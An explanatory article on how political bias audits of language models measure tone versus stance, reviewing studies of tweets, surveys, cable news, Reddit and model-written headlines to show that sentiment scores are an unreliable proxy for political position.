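# Sentiment and stance in audits of political bias in language models

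## What tone, stance and a political bias audit are

A political bias audit examines which political side, if any, a language model favours in its answers. A language model is a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts on contested issues, scores the answers and reports a political lean. Many audits score how positive or negative the wording of each answer is, which free software can do almost instantly, and treat the result as the side the model takes. These are separate properties, so a score for wording may be a poor measure of the side an answer takes.

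Suppose a user asks a model about a proposal to cap yearly rent increases. Here are two possible answers, both invented:

> Tenants deserve secure homes, and the campaigners for a rent cap bring warmth and energy to that cause. The best hope for renters is building plenty of homes, and a city that does so will flourish without a cap.

> Landlords are forcing families out, children are losing their schools, and the misery is spreading to every district. Unless the city caps rents, this crisis will wreck thousands more lives.

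The first answer is warm and opposes the cap. The second is grim and supports it. Two more invented sentences complete the set of combinations:

| | For the rent cap | Against the rent cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive wording** | "The rent cap is a wonderful idea that will bring tenants security and joy." | The first answer: praise for the campaigners, hope for new building, no cap |
| **Negative wording** | The second answer: misery and crisis unless the city caps rents | "The rent cap is a terrible idea that will ruin landlords and leave homes to rot." |

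An auditor wants to know an answer's stance, but a measure of wording captures its tone. If every positive answer favored its subject and every negative answer opposed it, the auditor could infer stance from tone. How closely the two match varies between bodies of writing, and researchers have measured this for tweets and survey responses.

### Tone, targeted sentiment and stance

Tone is how positive or negative the wording of a text is, whatever the text is about. A sentiment score is a number or label that measures the tone of a whole text. Sentiment analysis, the field that produces such scores, took shape around 2000 with work on customer reviews, where tone is a good guide to opinion because reviewers write to praise or complain. Tone is a less reliable guide in other kinds of text. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field, gives the example "The war in Syria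 has created a refugee crisis". The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader reporting it, so the developer of a scorer has to decide in advance whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral.

Targeted sentiment is the positive or negative feeling that a text expresses towards one named person or thing in it, so it is narrower than overall tone. A restaurant review that praises the food and condemns the service has two targeted sentiments but one mixed overall tone. The survey *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) describes the task as starting from a text and an entity within it.

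Stance is the position a text takes for or against a stated target, which is a person, policy or proposition that the researcher chooses in advance. The text need not mention the target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) uses this tweet from the 2016 American presidential race as an example: "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." The tweet's sentiment towards Bush is favourable, but the chosen target is Donald Trump, whom the tweet never names. A reader who knows that Trump was in the same line-up can infer that the writer is probably against him. The tweet's stance can be identified only once a target is named. It is for Bush and probably against Trump, but a reader can't tell from it what the writer thinks of rent control.

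Mohammad and colleagues asked their human annotators separate questions about stance and tone. For stance, annotators saw a tweet and a target, and chose what they could infer about the writer's outlook on that target. The options allowed for indirect evidence, such as support for an ally or an attack on a rival. For tone, annotators saw only the tweet and answered a question about what kind of language the speaker was using. Mohammad and colleagues chose that wording so that annotators would focus on the words rather than on whether the events in the tweet were good or bad for them.

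Rewording the target can reverse the label. In a tweet from the same work, the writer protests that pregnant women are "more than walking incubators". The right label for this tweet is "favour" if the target is "legalization of abortion", but "against" if the target is "pro-life movement".

Some texts don't reveal the writer's stance, even when their tone is clear. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) gives the example of a message grieving over civilian deaths. Its tone is plainly negative, but the writer may be a supporter of Palestine or someone mourning Israeli hostages. When the text offers no clue, the usual label is "neither", which is different from neutral. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses", an example from Mohammad and colleagues, is evidence of a neutral stance towards her, while a tweet about the weather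 isn't evidence of any stance.

### Poles, political sides and slant

An audit that reports a direction needs a scale that runs between two opposed positions on an issue, called poles. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), an audit of answers on policy issues and armed conflicts, gives every topic two poles, such as an expansive and a restrictive position on immigration. Chalkidis prefers the word "stance" to "bias" because social scientists use "bias" for a departure from rationality or fairness, and a contested political position need not be irrational or unfair.

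*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), an audit built around that year's Swedish election, records an answer as "pro" when it agrees with the proposition as written. Agreement places a model on one political side for some propositions and on another side for others, so a model with many "pro" answers is not necessarily left-wing or right-wing. To translate poles into political sides, an auditor must decide separately for each issue which party or camp holds which pole.

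A text can also favour a side without taking a position. A third answer about the rent cap might develop four arguments against it at length, give one argument in favour half a sentence, and close by remarking that reasonable people disagree. Its tone may be even and a judge may well label its stance neutral, but few supporters of the cap would call it fair. Slant is the favouring of one political side in an answer by any means, including what the answer selects and emphasises. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores "asymmetric coverage" of this sort as its own form of bias, separate from charged language that amplifies the user's view. The mechanism is familiar from research on news. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of the concepts that language researchers use for viewpoints, describes framing as choosing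 what to present, highlighting parts of it, and presenting some information as the part and other information as the whole.

Economists use "slant" more narrowly. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) follows their method. It takes words and phrases from speeches in the United States Congress, weights them by political side, and uses the weights to score a comment from –1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Because this score measures vocabulary, it would pick up an answer that borrows a party's phrases but could miss the lopsided answer about rents.

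### The dispute over how to define stance

Researchers agree that stance needs a target, but they disagree about what the text must express towards it. Mohammad and colleagues define stance as whether the author is in favour of the target, against it or neutral. The political scientists Bestvater and Monroe define it as an attitude relative to a target, specifically how positive or negative the text is about that target rather than in general. In practice, this makes targeted sentiment a way of measuring stance. Burnham (2023) rejects this approach in *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists. Burnham defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition and sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence, so either can vary while the other stays fixed.

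Two of Burnham's examples show where the disagreement lies. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" has a happy tone and a stance against Trump. Targeted sentiment works well here, since the feeling towards Trump himself is negative. It works less well for "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which answers yes to the question "Are you voting for Joe Biden?" but doesn't show how the writer feels. The writer may be an enthusiast, or a dejected progressive who regards Biden as the least bad option. A coder who records positive sentiment towards Biden has ruled out the second possibility without evidence. Burnham objects that one variable cannot represent both a person's answer and the emotion with which they give it.

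He draws support from an older definition by the linguists Biber and Finegan, who count feelings as one part of stance, along with attitudes, judgments and commitment to a proposition. Daffara and colleagues take a similar view. They hold that sentiment always has an emotional component, while stance often has one but doesn't need it. One of their examples is a text against gun control that uses negative expressions to support a pro-gun position, warning that a ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens".

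The attitude definition can reasonably be defended on the grounds that an attitude need not be a warm or cold feeling. If calm approval counts, the two definitions will lead to the same label for most texts. The attitude definition also has the advantage of applying directly to people and groups, so "Hillary Clinton" can be a target. Burnham's definition requires a proposition, so someone must first write a question about Clinton that the text is supposed to answer, and the wording of that question can affect the label.

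The choice of definition matters most for statements that take a clear position in unemotional language, such as "The city should adopt the rent cap." If targeted sentiment is read strictly as feeling, this sentence is neutral toward the cap, even though it agrees with the proposition that the city should adopt it. Language models can produce a lot of prose like this, which is a good reason for an auditor to side with Burnham on this point. Defining stance more broadly, as a position for or against a stated target or proposition, includes such statements and also allows for targets that are people.

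Both camps can also accept the same test for applying a label. AlDayel and Magdy's survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) treats a text as having a stance towards a target if a reader can infer that stance from the text. The inference has to be one a reader would probably make, but it doesn't have to follow by strict logic.

### The four steps of an audit

An audit has four steps. The auditor first writes or collects prompts. OpenAI used about 500, covering 100 topics with five questions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. The second step is to send the prompts to the model and store its answers. In the third step, scoring, a person or a program turns each answer into a label or a number. Chalkidis gives this job to three model judges, which are language models that label the answers of the model under audit.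 They place each answer on a five-point scale, where 1 sides exclusively with pole A, 3 is neutral or ambivalent and 5 sides exclusively with pole B, and the majority label counts. The last step, aggregation, combines the labels into a result for the issue. In Chalkidis's audit the result is a lean:

lean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N – 3

Here s₁ to s_N are the labels of the N answers that did not refuse the request. The lean runs from –2 (always pole A) to +2 (always pole B). Four answers labelled 3, 3, 4 and 5 average 3.75, a lean of 0.75 towards pole B. Some audit scores don't show which side an answer favours. OpenAI's, which runs from 0 to 1, measures only how much bias the answer contains.

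At the scoring step, an auditor wants to measure the stance of each answer. Several published audits use a sentiment scorer for this step, which measures tone instead. Tone then serves as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one the researcher wants. Averaging ten thousand tone scores gives a very precise figure for average tone, but that figure does not measure political lean, even if the results table labels it "lean".

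### How a sentiment scorer works

The simplest scorers look words up in a list. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built a widely used one, VADER, for social media posts. Ten people rated each candidate word, abbreviation or emoticon from –4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 items whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters did not differ too widely. "Good" is rated 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" –2.5.

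Rules then adjust these values for context. Capital letters, exclamation marks and words such as "extremely" strengthen a word's value, while words such as "marginally" weaken it. The program also checks the three words before a rated word for a negation that would reverse its value. If a sentence contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", "great" falls from 3.1 to 1.55 and "horrible" goes from –2.5 to –3.75. The two sum to –2.2, so the sentence is rated negative. Finally, the program rescales the total to a compound score between –1 and +1.

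Turning that score into a label requires thresholds, and sources give different ones. Hutto and Gilbert count a text as neutral between –0.05 and +0.05, while the VADER documentation's *About the Scoring* gives –0.5 and +0.5 as typical thresholds. An answer that scores 0.3 is positive by the first rule and neutral by the second.

This procedure does not take a target into account. "Keeping the rent cap would be horrible" and "Repealing the rent cap would be horrible" take opposite sides on the cap, but both get their negative tone from "horrible", which has the same value in each sentence.

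Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of using a word list. In Mohammad's description, people label texts as positive, negative or neutral, software represents each text as a series of numbers, and a learning algorithm finds the patterns that go with each label. It then predicts labels for new texts, and the developers check its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. Recent classifiers start from a network that has already learned general patterns of language from huge amounts of raw text, such as BERT, whose training material included all of Wikipedia. A few thousand labelled sentences may then be enough to adapt it. Such a classifier can take far more context into account than a word list can, but if its training labels record tone, it learns to predict tone.

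An auditor can also ask a language model for the sentiment of an answer, but the word "sentiment" is ambiguous. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, points out that researchers have used it for emotion, opinion, expected market movements and a vague dimension of good and bad, sometimes for several of these at once. He compares it to a double-barrelled survey question, which combines two questions but allows only one reply. "The sentiment of this answer about the rent cap" could mean the answer's tone or its position on the cap, and the label the model returns does not show which of the two it describes.

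## How well sentiment predicts stance in human political writing

Tone could still be a workable proxy for stance if the two usually went together. Checking this requires texts that people have labelled for both. Mohammad and colleagues built the first such collection of tweets. Its 4,163 tweets cover atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion and the proposition "Climate change is a real concern".

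The researchers started from more than two million tweets that contained a relevant hashtag, such as #Hillary4President or #HillNo, and kept only those with the hashtag at the end. They removed the hashtag because it would have revealed the stance, and for each target they sampled equally from supportive, hostile and ambiguous hashtags. At least eight people judged the stance of each tweet, and the researchers dropped the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of the judges agreed. Some months later, at least five people labelled the sentiment of each remaining tweet. They counted mockery as negative and put tweets with mixed or neutral wording in a third group.

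About half the tweets opposed their target, and about 61% used negative language. Annotators marked fewer than 1% as neutral in stance, so Mohammad and colleagues merged "neutral" and "no clue" into one label, "neither". Neutral stances may not be as rare in text written by language models.

### The oracle test

A test with real software mixes two sources of error, because the program may misread the tone and the tone may not reveal the stance. In what they called an oracle test, Mohammad and colleagues used the human tone labels in place of a classifier's output, which removed the first source of error. For each target, they tried reading positive tweets as "favour" and negative ones as "against", tried the reverse, and kept whichever scored better. Tweets with no clear tone counted as "neither". The result is a ceiling for any sentiment scorer used in this way, because choosing the better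 reading requires the true stance labels, which a researcher would not normally have.

The score is built on F1, a standard measure of how well a program finds one kind of text. Suppose 40 of 100 tweets are against a target, and a program labels 50 tweets "against", 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "against" labels that are right, is 30/50, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the real "against" tweets that it finds, is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

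F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 0.67. Mohammad and colleagues average the F1 for "favour" and the F1 for "against", and report the result out of 100. On the 1,249 tweets that they held back for testing, the scores were:

| Target | Always guessing the commoner stance | Perfect tone labels (oracle) | Word-based stance classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
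| Climate change is a real concern | 42.1 | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Legalization of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 | 66.4 |
| **Average over targets** | 40.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 |
| **All tweets pooled** | 65.2 | 57.2 | 69.0 |

The simple classifier in the last column learned from 2,914 other tweets which short runs of words and letters go with each stance on each target.

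Averaged over the targets, perfect tone labels score 53.1, better than guessing but worse than the simple classifier. The scores vary widely by target. Tone does slightly better than the classifier for atheism, feminism and Clinton, one point better than guessing for abortion, and worse than guessing for climate change. The climate score is unstable because only 11 of the climate test tweets were "against".

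The pooled row reverses the order of tone and guessing because the score averages F1 for "favour" and "against". Within one target, a constant guess scores zero on the stance it never predicts. Always answering "favour" on climate change gives an F1 of about 84 for "favour" and 0 for "against", which averages to 42.1. When the tweets are pooled, the guesses are "favour" for climate change and "against" for the other four targets, so they score above zero on both stances. Knowing only the more common stance on each issue would therefore give a higher pooled score than knowing the exact tone of every tweet.

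The atheism result also depends on treating positive language as a sign of opposition. In the test tweets on atheism, 59% used positive language but 73% were against atheism, which makes sense if believers oppose it by praising God. If positive tweets had been counted as "favour", the score could not have exceeded about 53, so the 65.8 must come from counting them as "against". A researcher who assumed that positive language meant support would have misjudged the stance of many of these writers.

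Tone also appears in many texts that have no stance on the target. Among the training tweets, 26% were labeled "neither" for stance, but only 6% were labeled "neither" for tone. Any rule that infers stance from tone will therefore assign a stance to most of the tweets that have none.

### Opinions about something else

Many tweets reveal a stance on a target by praising or blaming someone or something else, as the tweet about Jeb Bush did with Trump. Of the tweets against a target, 26.5% voiced an opinion about something other than the target, compared with 5.1% of the tweets in favour. Some targets were also hard to find in the text. About 67% of the abortion tweets, including one that reads "Who speaks for the baby?", contained none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

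These tweets account for much of the failure of the oracle test. When the opinion was about the target, predictions from perfect tone labels scored 61.0 on average over the targets. When it was about something else, they scored 30.0, barely above the 28.6 for guessing. An ordinary sentiment classifier scored about 76 on both groups, so the difficulty was in inferring stance toward the target from tone rather than in detecting the tone.

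Giving the oracle information about which tweets were about something other than the target raised its average only from 53.1 to 56.1, and most of the gain came from the Clinton tweets. That information does not show whether the other person or thing is an ally or a rival of the target, and the same sentiment implies opposite stances in the two cases. Adding sentiment word lists to the stance classifier lowered its average from 58.0 to 56.4, although the same lists clearly improved the classifier that Mohammad and colleagues trained to detect tone.

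Mohammad and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they designed their sampling to capture tweets whose opinions were about something other than the target. The 26.5% is therefore not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and the oracle might do better on tweets collected in another way.

### A march, a president and a judge

In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe (2023) tested the link between sentiment and stance on three larger or more natural sets of political texts. All three sets concern controversial events or people in American politics, and every text is labeled positive or negative for tone and approving or opposing for stance. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

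| | Women's March tweets | Survey answers on Trump | Kavanaugh tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 19,612 | 7,146 | 3,660 |
| Share of positive texts that approve | 96% | 68% | 57% |
| Share of negative texts that approve | 63% | 18% | 53% |
| Correlation between tone and stance | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that tone and stance always matched, and 0 that knowing one gave no help with the other.

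The Women's March of January 2017 was a protest in Washington and many other cities against the agenda of the incoming Republican administration. Felmlee and colleagues scored 2.5 million tweets about it with VADER, found the tone positive on average, and concluded that the movement enjoyed broad support. Burnham notes that VADER's creators describe it both as a dictionary of emotional valence and as a tool for opinion mining, which encourages this use. Bestvater and Monroe labelled a new sample of the tweets by hand. Nearly all the positive tweets expressed approval of the march, but so did 63% of the negative ones, because marchers were angry with the government. One told Congress that it did "NOT have a blank check" to undo decades of progress. Felmlee and colleagues were right that the march was popular among these users, but the tone scores understated its popularity.

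The second set comes from a national survey that asked people what about American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. Bestvater and Monroe used the answers that mentioned Donald Trump. They counted answers to the "proud" and "hopeful" questions as positive and answers to the "angry" and "worried" questions as negative, and they took each respondent's stance from a separate rating of Trump. Tone and stance matched in 76% of the answers. Among the mismatches, one respondent was proud of "the democrats standing up to Trump", and others worried that a Democratic president would undo his work. Neither label comes from reading the answer, so some of the mismatched answers may not sound positive to a reader, or may not reveal what the respondent thinks of Trump.

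The third set dates from 2018, when the United States Senate was considering Brett Kavanaugh for the Supreme Court and Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexually assaulting her when both were teenagers. Three quarters of the tweets were negative. Kavanaugh's supporters were furious about the delay and an accusation they thought false, while his opponents were appalled that the Senate might confirm him. Positive tweets were also mixed, since a writer could praise Kavanaugh's character or call Ford a hero. Kavanaugh's supporters wrote 53% of the negative tweets and 57% of the positive ones.

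Noisy labels can push a correlation towards zero, and the tone labels for the Kavanaugh tweets were noisy. In an appendix to their article, Bestvater and Monroe report that two coders who labelled the same 200 tweets agreed on stance in 98% of cases and on tone in 81%. Because most of the tweets were negative, much of the agreement on tone could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.95 for stance but only 0.30 for tone. Sarcasm caused some of the disagreement. One tweet reads, "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation." One coder took the congratulations at face value and the other did not, but both saw that the writer opposed Kavanaugh. Even so, a correlation of 0.03 is so small that it would stay close to zero after a generous correction for noise.

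Keeping only strongly worded texts did little to strengthen the correlation between sentiment and stance in Bestvater and Monroe's data. They split each set of texts by the strength of the VADER scores. The correlation rose slightly for the strongly worded tweets about the march, from 0.42 to 0.48, but did not change meaningfully for the survey answers (0.52 and 0.49) or the Kavanaugh tweets (0.05 and 0.03).

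### Why a better sentiment classifier does not help

VADER is a word list with some rules, so a natural response is to replace it with something more capable. Bestvater and Monroe compared it with two trained classifiers. One was a support vector machine, an older method that here worked from word frequencies, and the other used BERT. They trained a version of each on the tone labels and another on the stance labels, then measured how well every version predicted both. These are F1 scores on texts held back from training:

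| | Trump answers: tone | Trump answers: stance | Kavanaugh tweets: tone | Kavanaugh tweets: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.754 | 0.514 |
| Support vector machine, trained on tone | 0.831 | 0.723 | 0.943 | 0.514 |
| BERT, trained on tone | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.954 | 0.582 |
| BERT, trained on stance | 0.741 | 0.854 | 0.576 | 0.938 |

BERT is the best sentiment classifier in the table. On the Trump answers, its F1 falls from 0.875 to 0.724 when the task changes from tone to stance. On the Kavanaugh tweets, it falls from 0.954 to 0.582, not far above the score for random labels. The same network reaches 0.938 on those tweets after training on stance labels. The tweets therefore contain enough evidence for BERT to predict stance well, but training on tone does not teach it to use that evidence.

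Replacing the support vector machine with BERT improved tone classification in the Trump answers by more than four points, but improved stance prediction by only a tenth of a point. As a sentiment classifier improves, its labels get closer to the true tone, so its accuracy at predicting stance approaches the rate at which true tone and stance match. That rate was 76% for the Trump answers and 49% for the Kavanaugh tweets, and better tone classification cannot be relied on to raise stance accuracy above it. In the Women's March tweets, tone and stance matched 78% of the time, but labelling every tweet "approving" would have been right 87% of the time.

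A sentiment classifier that handles context better still measures tone rather than stance. Bestvater and Monroe contrast "I love all these protesters" with "I'd love it if all these protesters got arrested". BERT can distinguish the two uses of "love", but its predictions are still of tone because it was trained on tone labels.

### How the error reaches a study's conclusions

Researchers usually want to relate the labels they give texts to something else, and a poor proxy can hide a real relationship. Bestvater and Monroe checked this with a relationship they had good reason to expect, that conservatives would be less likely to approve of the Women's March and more likely to approve of Trump and of Kavanaugh's confirmation. They measured ideology independently of the texts, using survey respondents' self-descriptions and, for Twitter users, the political figures each user followed. They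 then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of approval change with each step from liberal to conservative.

For Kavanaugh, the hand-made stance labels gave an ideology coefficient of 2.16, meaning that each step to the right multiplied the odds of approval by nearly nine. Labels from the stance-trained BERT gave 1.37, or a factor of about four. Labels from the tone-trained BERT gave –0.005, which is almost no relationship between ideology and approval. A researcher relying on the tone-trained BERT's labels would have concluded that liberals and conservatives disliked Kavanaugh equally.

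The same distortion was milder in the other two cases. For Trump, the coefficient was 2.20 with respondents' own ratings, 0.99 with the stance-trained BERT and 0.41 with the tone-trained one. For the march, which conservatives should approve of less, it was –1.87 with hand labels, –0.76 with a stance-trained BERT and –0.35 with VADER. Measuring tone gave the right direction in both cases but made the public look far less divided than it was.

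Stance-trained classifiers also make mistakes, so they made the links look weaker too, and much weaker for the march, but the divide was still visible. Finding no difference in tone scores between two groups is weak evidence that they agree.

### Cable news

In *Developing a Natural Language Understanding Model to Characterize Cable News Bias*, Benson and Cruickshank (2023) studied professional speech rather than tweets or survey answers. They took 14,000 transcripts of programmes shown in 2020 on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and picked out the most frequently named people, places and organisations in each. They first scored the sentences with VADER, but later replaced these scores with labels from GPT-4. When a name was the main subject of a sentence, they asked GPT-4 whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards it. They call this stance, but other researchers call it targeted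 sentiment.

They then computed how similarly each pair of programmes treated the names that both discussed. Similarity on a name ranged from 0, for two programmes whose average scores were at opposite extremes, to 1, for two with the same average score. If the method worked, some pairs should have been much more alike than others. With VADER, the standard deviation of the similarities, a measure of their spread, averaged only 0.05, so nearly all pairs looked about equally similar. With the GPT-4 labels, it averaged 0.16.

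The wider spread of GPT-4's scores doesn't by itself prove that GPT-4 is more accurate than VADER, because GPT-4 could only return –1, 0 or 1, and labels like these tend to produce larger differences than VADER's graded scores. The order of the programmes is better evidence. In April 2020, VADER gave programmes from all three networks similar average scores for their coverage of "Trump" and of "Democrats". GPT-4 generally rated CNN and MSNBC as more negative than Fox towards Trump and more positive towards Democrats, as most viewers would expect. However, Benson and Cruickshank had no hand-labelled transcripts, so they could not measure how often GPT-4 was wrong.

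Their explanation matches the pattern in the Kavanaugh tweets. The statements that an investigation into Trump "is fraudulent" and that it "reveals President Trump's failures" are both negative, but the first defends him and the second attacks him. Programmes on opposing networks can cover the same scandal in equally harsh language, and they will then get similar scores for tone.

### War

Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, extends this result to a much larger sample of 2.7 million Reddit comments on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, posted between October 2023 and May 2025. Oded classified about 441,000 comments as pro-Israel and 407,000 as pro-Palestinian, while the rest had no identifiable side. A separate sentiment model then scored their tone. Both sides were negative on average throughout the period, and pro-Palestinian comments were more negative by only about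 0.05 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person who drew one comment from each side and guessed that the more negative one was pro-Palestinian would be right about 51% of the time.

Machine-made stance labels are a weakness here because mislabelled comments make the two sides' averages look more alike. Among 1,057 comments labelled by one annotator, Oded's classifier assigned 13% of the pro-Israel comments and 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian ones to the opposite side. Oded's correction for these errors enlarges the gaps between the two groups by a little under a third, which would still leave the difference in tone below 0.1 standard deviations. The correction assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to a comment's tone, which may not hold for sarcastic or abusive comments.

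Differences in tone that are tiny overall can be larger within a topic. Oded found wider gaps in discussions of Palestinian identity than in discussions of policy. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* found that, among messages that used words about death and destruction, 62% of pro-Palestine messages were negative, compared with 45% of pro-Israel ones. The study attributes this gap to the two sides' situations, with pro-Israel channels often reporting the results of military operations in a factual style and pro-Palestine channels more often describing their own losses.

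### What decides whether tone and stance align

Sentiment is a good guide to stance when a text evaluates only the target. Reviews are the standard case, and Bestvater and Monroe accept that sentiment works well there. Posts about a named politician can be similar. *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) reports a strong correlation between sentiment and stance in *P-Stance*, a collection of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. Most tweets against these politicians were moderately or very negative, and most tweets in their favour were positive.

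The same work finds that "against" tweets are also mainly negative in the collection of Mohammad and colleagues. This is compatible with the poor score in the oracle test. About 61% of all tweets in that collection are negative, so most "against" tweets could be negative even if tone and stance were unrelated. A real association may also be too weak for labelling individual texts. In the Women's March tweets, tone and stance have a correlation of 0.44, but a negative tweet about the march was still more likely to come from a supporter than from an opponent.

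Sentiment predicts stance less well when both sides have a grievance, as in a scandal or a war, and differ over whom they blame. For this reason, tone is almost useless as a guide to stance in the Kavanaugh tweets and the Reddit comments. Protests fall in between. Supporters write both warm and bitter messages because they are proud of the movement and angry about whatever provoked it, while most opponents are simply hostile.

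The wording of the target also matters. People who agree that climate change is a real concern may well sound worried, because they are agreeing that something is wrong. Of the test tweets on that target, 73% were in favour and 51% used negative language. If a target has a popular rival, as atheism has in religion, opponents can express their position just by praising the rival, so a positive tone may indicate opposition.

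The relationship between sentiment and stance can also change over time. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. In the Telegram study, about 30% of pro-Israel messages and 31% of pro-Palestine messages were negative in the two weeks before the attack. The figures were 45% and 22% in the first week after it, and 43% and 38% in the second. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study grouped messages by side with a classifier that was right about 72% of the time. But treating negative tone as a sign of support for Israel would have had some success in the first week after the attack and very little in the two weeks before it, though the same channels were arguing for the same sides.

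## Audits that scored the sentiment of model output

Researchers first scored the sentiment of model-written text to look for prejudice against social groups. In a typical test, a model completes an opening such as "The woman worked as" hundreds of times, and the researcher compares the average sentiment of the results with that for "The man worked as". In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) questioned general sentiment as a measure of bias and proposed an alternative called regard. BOLD, which Dhamala and colleagues released in 2021, supplies a dataset and metrics for measuring bias in open-ended text. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) count BOLD among the early research on political bias in language models.

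### Regard for a group

Regard is how favourably a text leads readers to see a group. Sheng and colleagues gave the example "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", where XYZ stands for a member of the group. Two popular sentiment analysers rated the sentence neutral, although most readers would think less of XYZ. Sentiment and regard can also be opposite. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is negative in sentiment but positive in regard.

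Sheng and colleagues collected sentences that language models had written about women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people to find out how often sentiment and regard differ. Half of the openings concerned respect ("was known for") and half concerned occupation ("worked as"). They replaced the group's name with XYZ so that it would not sway the annotators, and three people labelled each of 360 sentences for both sentiment and regard. The annotators judged regard about as consistently as sentiment. On the labels positive, neutral and negative, Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several annotators, was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment.

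The next table gives Spearman correlations for the 302 sentences that Sheng and colleagues kept. A value of 1 means that two sets of labels put the sentences in the same order.

| | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

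Sentences about respect contain many adjectives that convey both tone and regard, so the human labels for sentiment and regard almost coincide. Sentences about jobs usually have plainer wording, and their regard labels depend more on the reader's opinion of the job. VADER matches the regard labels less well than the human sentiment labels do because it also misreads some of the tone.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be in a random sample. For each opening, Sheng and colleagues chose three sentences that VADER had scored as positive and three it had scored as negative. They left out sentences it had scored as neutral, which would tend to include plainly worded insults like the pimp example.

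They also trained a classifier on the regard labels and ran it on a larger set of generated sentences. Its negative scores generally differed more between groups than VADER's did, so they warned that sentiment analysis may understate bias. The classifier's accuracy of nearly 80% was measured on only 30 test sentences.

Regard improves on general sentiment because it has a target, but it relies on readers agreeing about what reflects well on someone. Most people have a low opinion of pimping, but they disagree about restricting abortion, so a sentence saying that a senator voted to restrict it could improve one reader's opinion of the senator and worsen another's. Agreement on regard may be hard to reach even without party politics. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (2023) reports considerable variation among three annotators who labelled regard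 in generated text about population groups in New Zealand.

### Headlines: stance and wording measured separately

Bang and colleagues designed an early political audit that measured a model's position and its wording separately. They tested eleven publicly downloadable models on ten policy issues, such as gun control and the death penalty, and four events or disputes, such as the war between Russia and Ukraine. Each model wrote 1,000 news headlines per topic in response to a neutral request.

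To measure stance on the ten policy issues, they asked the same model for more headlines, this time specifying a side, for example "Pro same-sex marriage" or "Anti same-sex marriage". These headlines served as anchors. A program called SentenceBERT then turned every headline into a series of numbers, so that headlines with similar meanings had similar numbers. For each neutral-request headline, Bang and colleagues found the most similar anchor on each side and computed:

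stance score = average similarity to the nearest "pro" anchor – average similarity to the nearest "anti" anchor

If the two averages were 0.70 and 0.62, the model would get a score of 8% in support of the policy. When the difference was not significant at the 1% level, they called the model neutral. They did not score stance on the four events because people can hold many positions on them.

Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and policy issue came out neutral, but with so many headlines, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. Llama 2 13B counted as opposing the death penalty at 3.2% and as supporting same-sex marriage at 23%. The direction of a model's stance also varied by issue. Falcon 40B leaned conservative on reproductive rights and immigration but liberal on same-sex marriage. On reproductive rights, five models were in favour, five were against and one was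 neutral, so an average over models would have hidden the division.

To assess wording, Bang and colleagues identified the people, places and organisations that each model mentioned most and used a classifier trained on political news to label the sentiment towards each one. In the headlines on same-sex marriage, three models that supported it were negative towards "Same-Sex Marriage Ban" and positive towards same-sex couples. Both results are consistent with support for same-sex marriage, but the first would lower a tone score for the whole text and the second would raise it.

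Models that opposed the death penalty often mentioned Pope Francis, as in a headline about him urging world leaders to end its use. Readers need outside knowledge to infer a stance from warmth towards the Pope, just as they do with the praise for Jeb Bush in the tweet about the Republican line-up.

Another classifier checked each headline for biased wording. Headlines about same-sex marriage had the least biased wording of any topic, yet those from Llama 2 13B and another model, Solar, strongly supported it. This is evidence that a model's text can favour one side in restrained language. An auditor who checked only for loaded language would have ranked this topic as the least concerning.

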